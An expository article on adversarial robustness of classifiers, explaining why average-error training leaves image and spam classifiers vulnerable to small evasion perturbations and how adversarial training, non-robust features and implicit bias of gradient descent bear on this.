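# Why minimising training error leaves classifiers open to evasion, and what adversarial training changes

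## Average-error training and evasion attacks

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the usual way to train a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It selects the model with the lowest average loss on labelled training examples. Models trained this way can be highly accurate on new inputs of the same kind and still fail under an evasion attack, in which someone slightly changes an input to a model already in use in order to cause an error. The best-known countermeasure, adversarial training, trains the model on the worst altered version of each example that an attack can find. Researchers disagree about why ERM leaves models vulnerable to evasion and how much accuracy a model must give up to fix this.

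### What average-error training optimises

A classifier for two classes, such as spam (+1) and legitimate mail (−1), typically computes a score from the input and predicts the class whose label matches the score's sign. The margin is the score times the true label y. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means the score would have to change a lot to flip the prediction.

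A loss function assigns a penalty to each answer. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. However, it is flat almost everywhere, which gives a gradient-based training method no direction. Practitioners therefore train on smoother substitutes. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, lists the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin m, the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and the squared difference between label and score. The logistic loss is about 0.13 at a margin of 2 and about 2.13 at a margin of −2.

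The quantity one would like to make small is the population risk, the expected loss over the distribution D that produces the inputs and their labels:

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody knows D, so training works with the average over a sample of n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

ERM picks the model f in a given family that has the smallest R̂. For a neural network, gradient descent only approximately minimises R̂.

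A model with a small average error on the sample normally also has a small population risk, because of the law of large numbers. For one fixed model and n independent draws from D, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 test images, the chance of being off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand.

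Training examples are a harder case because ERM chose the model for doing well on them. The classical remedy is to require R̂ and R to be close for every model in the family at once. For a family of N models, this multiplies the bound by N, so the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of N. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data perfectly, which is why people in practice trust a held-out test set instead.

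Both arguments assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Mądry and Kolter, in the conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, describe this as a limitation of supervised learning in general, because deployed models receive inputs from other distributions. A new camera or a change of season is enough to shift the distribution. An attacker is a worse case because the attacker's inputs depend on the model. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for tracking gradual drift let the source of the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier.

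### Evasion, budgets and the worst case

Evasion attacks leave the training data unchanged, unlike poisoning attacks, which tamper with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies the two separately. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive systems.

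An evasion attacker takes an input x with true label y and looks for a change δ that raises the loss. Without a limit on δ this is trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, changing the true label along with the model's output. The attacker is therefore restricted to a perturbation set Δ of permitted changes, which should be small enough to preserve the true label. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ in Δ, that the model misclassifies even though its true label is still y.

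Most research defines Δ by a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a budget ε, the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and it lets the attacker trade one big change against many small ones. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes and tends to produce attacks on a few pixels, which Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, compare to salt-and-pepper noise. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also mention small rotations and translations, and advise choosing Δ based on the application.

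Adversarial risk is the expected loss when each input gives way to the worst one in its perturbation set:

R_adv(f) = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

If Δ contains only the zero change, the adversarial risk equals the population risk. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, prove that the adversarial risk under D equals the ordinary risk under a second distribution D′, obtained by moving every input to its worst permitted neighbour. D′ is never far from D, because no input moves further than the budget allows. The classical assumption fails because D′ depends on f. Retraining the model changes D′, so a test set collected beforehand cannot be a sample from it.

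A model can pass every ordinary test and still fail on carefully perturbed images because D almost never produces such images, so the population risk gives them almost no weight. Mądry and colleagues conclude that this failure is unsurprising, since neither the expected loss nor its sample average accounts for an adversary. This explanation is incomplete, because a model with low average error might still have turned out to be robust. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem, minimising R_adv instead of R.

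Most evaluations report clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In a 2026 replication, clean accuracy was 94.1% and robust accuracy was 0.7%. Evaluators usually cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so they estimate robust accuracy with a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower the estimate. Biggio and Roli object to quoting a single budget and recommend plotting accuracy against an increasing one, because the model that is most accurate without an attack may be less accurate than others at larger budgets.

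### What 8/255 means for an image

Most of the results here come from experiments on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The version of ImageNet in general use has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take these images in at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values each.

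The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale this range to 0–1. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, an attacker can therefore change each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most eight levels each in either direction, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a principled reason for the smallest perturbation budgets. An 8-bit image discards all information below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a smaller change. A budget of 8/255 is too large to justify this way. The argument for it is that people still see the same object after the change.

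The choice of norm matters as much as the size of the budget. If an ℓ∞ attacker changes all 3,072 colour values by the full 8/255, the change has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of that length could instead turn three colour values from zero to full brightness and leave the other 3,069 untouched. Robust accuracies measured under different norms or budgets are therefore not directly comparable.

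### The linear case

For a linear classifier one can work out the worst perturbation by hand. The score is w·x + b, with one weight per input value, and the margin is y(w·x + b). Adding δ changes the margin by

y·(w·δ) = Σ y wᵢ δᵢ.

An ℓ∞ attacker controls each δᵢ separately, within ±ε. Each term is lowest when δᵢ has size ε and the sign opposite to y wᵢ, and it then equals −ε|wᵢ|. Summed over all coordinates, the margin falls by exactly

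ε · Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. No other change within the budget does more damage. (Pixels already close to black or full brightness cannot always move the whole distance, which the formula ignores.)

Suppose a linear CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01 each, and ε = 8/255. The absolute weights add up to 30.72, so the attacker can move the score by 30.72 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. This lowers an image's margin from 0.5 to −0.46, so the classifier mislabels it, and its logistic loss doubles from 0.47 to 0.95.

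Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides the sign of each δᵢ, the terms mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) is ε times the ℓ2 length of the weights, or 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017. This is 55 times smaller than the shift the attack produces, even though every pixel moves as far as it does in the attack.

The factor of 55 is √3,072, and it grows with the size of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues write the attacker's effect as ε·m·n, for n weights of average size m, so it rises in proportion to n while the noise term rises only with √n. For ImageNet's 150,528 inputs, the ratio is about 388. The ratio is more dependable than the 0.96, which depends on the assumed weights. Whether 0.96 is enough to do harm depends on the classifier's margins on clean images, which this calculation doesn't determine.

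Experiments on real digits suggest that those margins can be thin. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier with the logistic loss, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits altered by the worst ℓ∞ perturbation with ε = 0.25. This perturbation can change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, far more than 8/255. They justify this size by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits.

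The formula also shows how two classifiers can be equally good under ERM but differ in robustness. Suppose that one input value equals the label y, either +1 or −1, while a hundred others each equal 0.01y. A classifier with weight 1 on only the first value and a classifier with weight 1 on only each of the hundred weaker values both have a margin of 1 on every example, so their average losses are identical. An attack with ε = 8/255 reduces the first classifier's margin to 0.97 and the second's to −2.14.

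Other norms give different penalties. An ℓ2 attacker lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ2 length of w. An ℓ1 attacker lowers it by ε times the largest absolute weight, and does best by putting the entire perturbation on the feature with that weight, which is roughly how the first attacks on spam filters worked.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Spammers were evading learned filters before anyone had a theory of evasion, by adding words typical of legitimate mail and misspelling words typical of spam. Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game between a classifier and an adversary who loses something with each change and gives up when the loss would exceed the gain. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up a log-odds contribution from each word, so its score is linear. They tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Without an attack,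 and at the mildest of the three penalties they set for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to a message, choosing those most typical of legitimate mail, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

A filter that anticipated the added words missed only 93 spam messages. That result depends on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and the spammer plays the expected strategy. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep responding to each other in the word-adding game, their strategies never stabilised. Good words lost their value once spammers overused them, then regained it after spammers moved on to others.

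Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, soon dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter, and gave efficient ways to learn enough about a linear classifier to attack it. Some researchers still hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear PDF malware detector, and guessed that the nonlinearity was protecting it.

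*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) treats evasion as an optimisation problem for any classifier with a differentiable score. The attacker changes a file to make its score as benign as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original. The algorithm takes small steps down the gradient of the score and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, projects the point back onto that region's boundary.

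One experiment tested evasion on PDF malware detectors that count keywords in a file. Since removing content tends to corrupt a PDF, the attacker could only add keywords. A linear detector, set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files by mistake, let almost all the malware through after 5 to 10 additions. As the ℓ1 formula implies, the attacker simply added the keyword whose weight helped evasion most until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 sample files.

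Neural networks at first looked much sturdier in these experiments because their scores were flat around most of the malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no useful direction. Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that moved the file towards regions dense with legitimate ones. Evasion then succeeded far more often, which showed that the earlier failures were mostly due to the attack's limitations. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method to evade nonlinear PDF detectors of the kind they had thought safe.

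Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues encountered the same phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, they were trying to interpret what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, expecting it to transform the background or the object itself. The changes were almost invisible, and Szegedy and colleagues named the altered images "adversarial examples". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2026 paper, still credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon. That is reasonable for neural networks on natural images, but Biggio and Roli call this dating a misconception for machine learning as a whole and begin with the 2004 work on spam.

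The two groups also posed different problems. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, which measures how sensitive a model is. The other group limited the size of the change and looked for the most damaging one within that limit. Biggio and Roli consider this closer to what a real attacker would do, since an attacker gains nothing by stopping just past the decision boundary.

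Szegedy and colleagues measured extreme sensitivity to adversarial distortions. One of their MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, made no errors on its training set and 1.64% on the test set, the kind of low error that empirical risk minimisation is meant to produce. But adversarial distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, by contrast, caused no errors on those images, and noise of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. A relatively large share of the adversarial examples built for one network also fooled others, including networks trained on entirely separate data.

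## The case that the training objective is at fault

A linear classifier is vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attack when its absolute weights have a large sum, but this doesn't explain why training produces such weights. Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology blames the training objective. Average loss falls whenever a model uses a pattern that predicts the label, even if an attacker could reverse that pattern with a tiny change to the input. If the data contain patterns that are both predictive and fragile, a model that minimises average loss perfectly will use them and therefore be fragile too.

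*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for an artificial data distribution. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) then argued that ordinary image datasets contain many such patterns, which it calls non-robust features.

This problem differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training sample, such as a background colour that happened to go with one class, so it does worse on new data. The usual remedy is more data or a penalty on complicated models. A non-robust feature is a real regularity that also holds on new data, so a larger sample only lets training estimate it more precisely. The two problems can occur together. Tsipras and colleagues point out that a finite sample also contains chance correlations, just as many tosses of a fair coin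 rarely give exactly half heads, and that standard training puts weight on these too.

### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one. For labels y of +1 and −1, the definitions are:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ. Its value then correlates with the label on clean data.
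- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. The correlation then survives the worst permitted change to each input.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Their classifier adds up features with weights w_f and a constant b, and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss they consider is the average margin with a minus sign in front. If the two classes are equally common, it equals

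−E[ y·(b + Σ w_f f(x)) ] = −Σ w_f · E[ y·f(x) ].

The right-hand side depends on a feature only through its usefulness, so a tail detector and an invisible texture that are equally correlated with the label are interchangeable. The logistic and hinge losses also depend on how the margins are distributed, but they still use only the values that features take on clean inputs. Only the adversarial loss penalises a feature because an attacker can reverse it.

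### A distribution whose best classifier is fragile

Tsipras and colleagues draw the label y at random and generate d + 1 input values from it:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise;

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1), independently of one another.

The first value is a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. The other d values are weak features, each normally distributed with a small mean that has the same sign as the label.

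With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time. But the noise is independent across the weak features, so averaging them cancels most of it. The average has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore four standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign is right 99.997% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.08 can subtract 0.08y from every weak feature, which moves each mean from 0.04y to −0.04y. The mean of their average is then four standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to 0.003%. Each change is small compared with the feature's noise, which has a standard deviation of 1. A change of 0.08 cannot flip the sign of x₁.

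Applying the definitions to this example, with each feature rescaled to variance one, gives these values:

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Clean accuracy alone | Robust accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.90 | 0.82 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 0.04 | −0.04 | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.97 | −0.97 | 99.997% | 0.003% |

The size of the budget matters a lot. Averaging still gives 97.7% robust accuracy at ε = 0.02, and 50% at ε = 0.04.

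The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the true distribution, combines the average with x₁ but still fails under the attack. It adds up evidence as log-odds, and x₁ contributes log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in one direction or the other. The weak features together contribute 2η·Σxᵢ, which is typically around 32, so x₁ almost never decides the answer. The classifier's accuracy is about 99.999% on clean inputs and 0.01% under the attack. More data cannot fix this, because the Bayes classifier already uses complete knowledge of the distribution.

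### The trade-off theorem

Tsipras and colleagues' first theorem covers every possible classifier for this distribution, linear or not. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

δ · p/(1 − p).

Here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation. The proof works because the attack makes examples of one class look like clean examples of the other. Call an example misleading if x₁ = −y, and regular if x₁ = y. After the attack, a regular example with label +1 has x₁ = +1 and weak features with mean −η. So does a clean misleading example with label −1. No classifier can tell the two apart, but their labels are opposite. A classifier is therefore right on attacked regular examples exactly as often as it is wrong on clean misleading ones.

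With p = 0.95, misleading examples make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore get at most a fifth of them wrong, and only if it makes no other errors. In that case, it correctly classifies a fifth of the attacked regular examples, which are 95% of the data, and none of the attacked misleading ones, so its robust accuracy is 19%.

The ceiling is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only x₁ reaches the 95% ceiling. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the ceiling by 19 points.

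### The training theorem

The trade-off theorem limits what classifiers can achieve, but it doesn't establish which classifier a training method will produce. The second theorem establishes this for a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained on the hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared length of its weights. In the theorem, the SVM minimises the expected loss over the true distribution, so sampling error doesn't affect the result.

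Suppose η ≥ 4/√d, p ≤ 0.975, and the penalty gives the weights length 1. Standard training then gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η. Adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of p, and the resulting classifier withstands any ε below 1.

In the proof for standard training, the best solution gives all the weak features equal weight because they have the same distribution, so they act as a single feature z = Σxᵢ/√d. When η = 4/√d, z has mean 4y and variance 1. If z had less weight than x₁, the misleading examples alone would contribute more than 0.016·(1 − p) to the average hinge loss. Putting all the weight on z brings the whole average below 0.0004, which is lower whenever p ≤ 0.975. So z gets at least as much weight as x₁, and x₁ can overrule it only when z is at least three standard deviations from its mean. This happens in about 0.1%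 of cases, so an attacker who reverses z reverses nearly every answer.

In adversarial training of a linear classifier, a weak feature with weight wᵢ adds η|wᵢ| to the average margin, and the attack removes ε|wᵢ|. With ε = 2η, the attack removes more than the feature adds, so the best weight is zero. The classifier then uses only x₁, which an attacker must change by at least 1 to cancel.

Tsipras and colleagues chose the SVM for mathematical convenience and write that the proof adapts easily to logistic regression. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) adds some evidence from a toy network trained on artificial data with 70 non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, whether features occurred often or rarely in the data. In some of these settings, standard training dropped none.

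### Faint features with little noise

A classifier can be fragile without relying on thousands of weak features. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary. The most accurate classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the features are independent, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance, so a faint feature with very little noise gets a very large weight.

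For example, let one feature have mean y and standard deviation 0.5, and another have mean 0.05y and standard deviation 0.0125. The weights are 4 and 320. Clean accuracy is above 99.99%, but an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.1 cuts it to about 0.4%, almost entirely by moving the second feature. Ilyas and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between two measures of distance. A shift of 0.1 in the second feature is eight standard deviations of the data, but it uses no more of the attacker's budget than a shift of 0.1 in any other direction.

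*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the weights with the lowest error under such an attack as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the budget. This amounts to treating every feature as noisier than it is. In the example, τ is about 0.024 and the weights become 3.7 and 2.1, which gives an accuracy of 98.0% on clean inputs and 96.6% under attack.

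Kumano's main result is about a simplified transformer that uses a few labelled examples of a new task to classify another input, without retraining. If the transformer is adversarially trained on many Gaussian tasks of this kind, its robust error on new ones approaches the lowest possible as the number of labelled examples grows. Standard training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

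### What carries over to real images

Tsipras and colleagues partly assume their conclusion in their data model. Its only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time and the attacker can reverse all the others, so no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust. They acknowledge this. People seem to be a counterexample for real images, since they still recognise the objects after a small perturbation. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because people don't use brittle features. They add that a model might still rely on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists.

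Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet training with any standard loss produces one that is accurate but fragile. The objective can therefore be at fault even where robustness does not require giving up accuracy. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study a linear model with blocks of features that differ in usefulness and robustness. They find that training can defend some directions without losing accuracy, while defending others forces a trade-off.

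In the model, the attacker also controls every feature directly. In a photograph, the attacker controls pixels, and a feature may depend on many of them in a complicated way. Reversing thousands of features at once could require a larger perturbation than the budget allows.

Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea by training linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST, where individual pixels can serve as features. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. This fits the theory that a pixel helps only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε. On the training images, an attack with ε = 0.2 reduced the standard classifier's accuracy to 14% and the adversarially trained one's to 76%. An ordinary classifier restricted to a few strongly correlated pixels was more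 robust than the adversarially trained one, which is good evidence that the choice of features caused the difference in robustness, at least for linear classifiers on simple images.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in CIFAR-10's images of trucks and frogs. No single linear component of the images was both useful and non-robust, but adding up many fragile, nearly useless components produced a feature that was both, as in the model.

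The model fits deep networks less well. It predicts equal clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues measured 79.6% clean accuracy and 41.9% robust accuracy. Either training did not find the most robust classifier or the model leaves out a large part of the problem. The main evidence that deep networks learn non-robust features comes from experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues trained them on relabelled adversarial images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical data, using a similar definition.

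### Objections to the definition

Goh also found a flaw in the definition of a non-robust feature. If a robust, useful feature is mixed with a fragile pattern unrelated to the label, the mixture still correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse it through the fragile part. The definition therefore counts the mixture as useful and non-robust, even though everything predictive in it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that a network trained on their relabelled images would have failed on ordinary test images if its features had been such mixtures.

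Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition "vacuous". For every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all the data and differs only on inputs the distribution never produces. Every distribution therefore has non-robust features, so we learn nothing particular about the data from their presence. This weakens the claim that the objective fully explains adversarial vulnerability. ERM cannot distinguish two functions that agree on all the data, so if a network learns the non-robust one, the reason must lie in the network or the training algorithm. The objection doesn't affect the two theorems, though, because their weak features improve accuracy on samples from the distribution.

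Robust and non-robust features may also be hard to separate in practice. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the non-robust features of neural networks depend on the same underlying patterns as the more robust ones. If so, adversarial training could not simply delete the non-robust features and keep the rest, although it does this in the SVM.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues take a more modest position than many readers assumed. They accept that some adversarial examples come from defects such as overfitting, and that the architecture may affect which features a network learns. But they argue that fixing those defects would not be enough to prevent adversarial examples, because a model without such defects could still rely on fragile features that are useful on clean data.

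### Why attacks transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. This would be surprising if each model's weaknesses came from chance details of its own weights. For example, if two linear classifiers each had 10,000 weights of equal size with random, unrelated signs, an attack built for one would typically shift the other's score by only 1% as much.

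If models learn their weaknesses from the data, adversarial examples that fool one model should also fool others. In the setting Tsipras and colleagues analyse, any standard classifier trained on enough data gives the weak features positive weight. An attacker can defeat all such classifiers, without seeing any of them, by subtracting 0.08y from each weak feature. Ilyas and colleagues extend this to deep networks, arguing that models trained on samples from the same distribution learn similar non-robust features.

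They tested the explanation by building adversarial examples against a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and training five architectures on those images, each labelled with the class the attack had aimed for. The architectures that were most accurate on ordinary test images after this training were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. The explanation predicts this pattern, though five architectures is a small sample.

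Nakkiran showed that an attack can be designed so that it rarely transfers to other networks. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 takes repeated steps that make a chosen wrong class more likely. Nakkiran changed each step so that it also kept ten separately trained copies of the network on the correct answer. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual attack fooled its target 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of attempts transferred to a newly trained network. The modified attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of attempts transferred. So a network also has weaknesses of its own, which the shared-feature account doesn't explain. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the result supports their explanation of transfer, because networks trained on these non-transferring examples learned little that helped on ordinary images.

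Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, use transfer to estimate how common each kind of weakness is. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network four times from different random starting points and measured how far each successful attack on the original shifted the average output of the copies. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of the attacks had almost no effect on the copies, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. By this measure, shared features account for nearly all ordinary attacks at the standard budget of 8/255, while weaknesses of the individual network matter more at smaller budgets. Because the measure assumes that transfer indicates shared features, it cannot independently confirm that explanation.

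*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that ordinary attacks transfer more strongly among adversarially trained classifiers than among standard ones, even across architectures. This is harder to explain if non-robust features are the main cause of transfer, because adversarial training should then reduce transfer by removing them. Adversarial training may leave fewer usable features, so that different models learn the same ones and share whatever weaknesses remain. Transfer would then be a sign that two models have learned similar features, but only weak evidence that those features are non-robust.

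## The case that networks and gradient descent are at fault

In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, even the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible average error, is fragile, so no training method could achieve both that error and robustness. Other researchers study data on which a robust network and a fragile one fit the training examples equally well. If training still reliably produces the fragile one, the cause must be the form of the network or gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights.

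### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the shape of the functions that networks compute. Most networks use units such as the ReLU, max(0, z), which is a straight line on either side of zero. Designers choose such units because they make gradient descent work well. Even with older, S-shaped units, they tune networks to stay mostly in the nearly linear middle of the curve. Such a network may be close to linear over the small region an attacker can reach, and the loss is then approximately

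L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x),

where the gradient ∇L(x) gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. As in the linear margin calculation, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation is δ = ε·sign(∇L(x)), which moves every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues named this one-step attack the fast gradient sign method.

If networks were strongly nonlinear at this scale, such a crude attack should often fail. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a maxout network, whose units are also piecewise linear, misclassify 89.4% of the digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the rescaled pixel values, it made a convolutional maxout network misclassify 87.15% of the images.

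Deep networks can in principle resist small adversarial changes to their inputs. Unlike a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate a function that stays constant around each training point while giving different outputs at different points. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore saw a trade-off in using near-linear units, which make networks easier to train but less robust. They also partly blamed the standard training objective, which does not require the learned function to be robust.

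But linearity alone does not determine how fragile a classifier is. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) added k·u to the weights of a linear classifier for MNIST 3s and 7s, where u is a direction in which the images hardly vary, such as edge pixels that are always blank. This barely changes the scores on real digits, and the test error stayed at 2.0% for every k they tried between 0 and 100. An attacker can still change an image along u, and the change needed becomes smaller as k grows. They did something similar to the first layer of a four-layer network that reads house numbers. Its accuracy stayed at 92.0%, while the median ℓ2 length of a successful attack fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

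The altered classifiers have as many inputs as the originals and are just as linear, so the difference comes only from the weights. Nothing in ordinary training would increase the weight on a blank pixel, so this example proves that such classifiers exist but doesn't show how networks become fragile. Still, it shows that the linear explanation doesn't account for why training arrives at bad weights.

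Networks are also less linear than the explanation suggests. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, one step would find the worst perturbation. But Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that projected gradient descent (PGD) typically succeeds more often than one-step attacks. PGD recalculates the gradient after each of many small steps, as the attack of Biggio and colleagues did.

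### Implicit bias

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in many ways. Implicit bias is gradient descent's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others, even though they all have the same loss. Researchers first studied it to explain why large networks do well on new data instead of overfitting. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that it can also leave networks open to evasion.

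Their proof starts from an earlier theorem about networks such as two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit and only their direction settles. In the limit of very small training steps, that direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution to this problem:

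minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ contains all the weights and N(x) is the network's output. Roughly speaking, gradient descent moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In a linear classifier, those weights also put the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, which is the most robust choice under ℓ2 attacks. In a network, small weights and a distant boundary can conflict.

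Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with d training inputs, each of length √d and each lying along a different axis. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks each have one neuron per example, and neuron j counts towards the label of example j:

- In the robust network, neuron j computes max(0, 2xⱼ·x/d − 1).
- In the fragile network, neuron j computes max(0, xⱼ·x/d).

Both networks output exactly the right label, +1 or −1, on every training example, because only the matching neuron is active. In the robust network, the other neurons are so far below their thresholds that an attacker must move the input by √d/2 before any of them responds. In the fragile network, the other neurons are exactly at their thresholds. If an attacker takes a positive example and adds 4/d times the sum of all the negative examples, each of the d/2 negative neurons rises by 4/d, so the output falls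 by 2, from +1 to −1.

This change has length 2√2, or about 2.8, for any d. With d = 10,000, the robust network withstands any change shorter than 50. But the fragile network has smaller weights and no thresholds, so it does better on the minimisation problem that describes where gradient descent goes.

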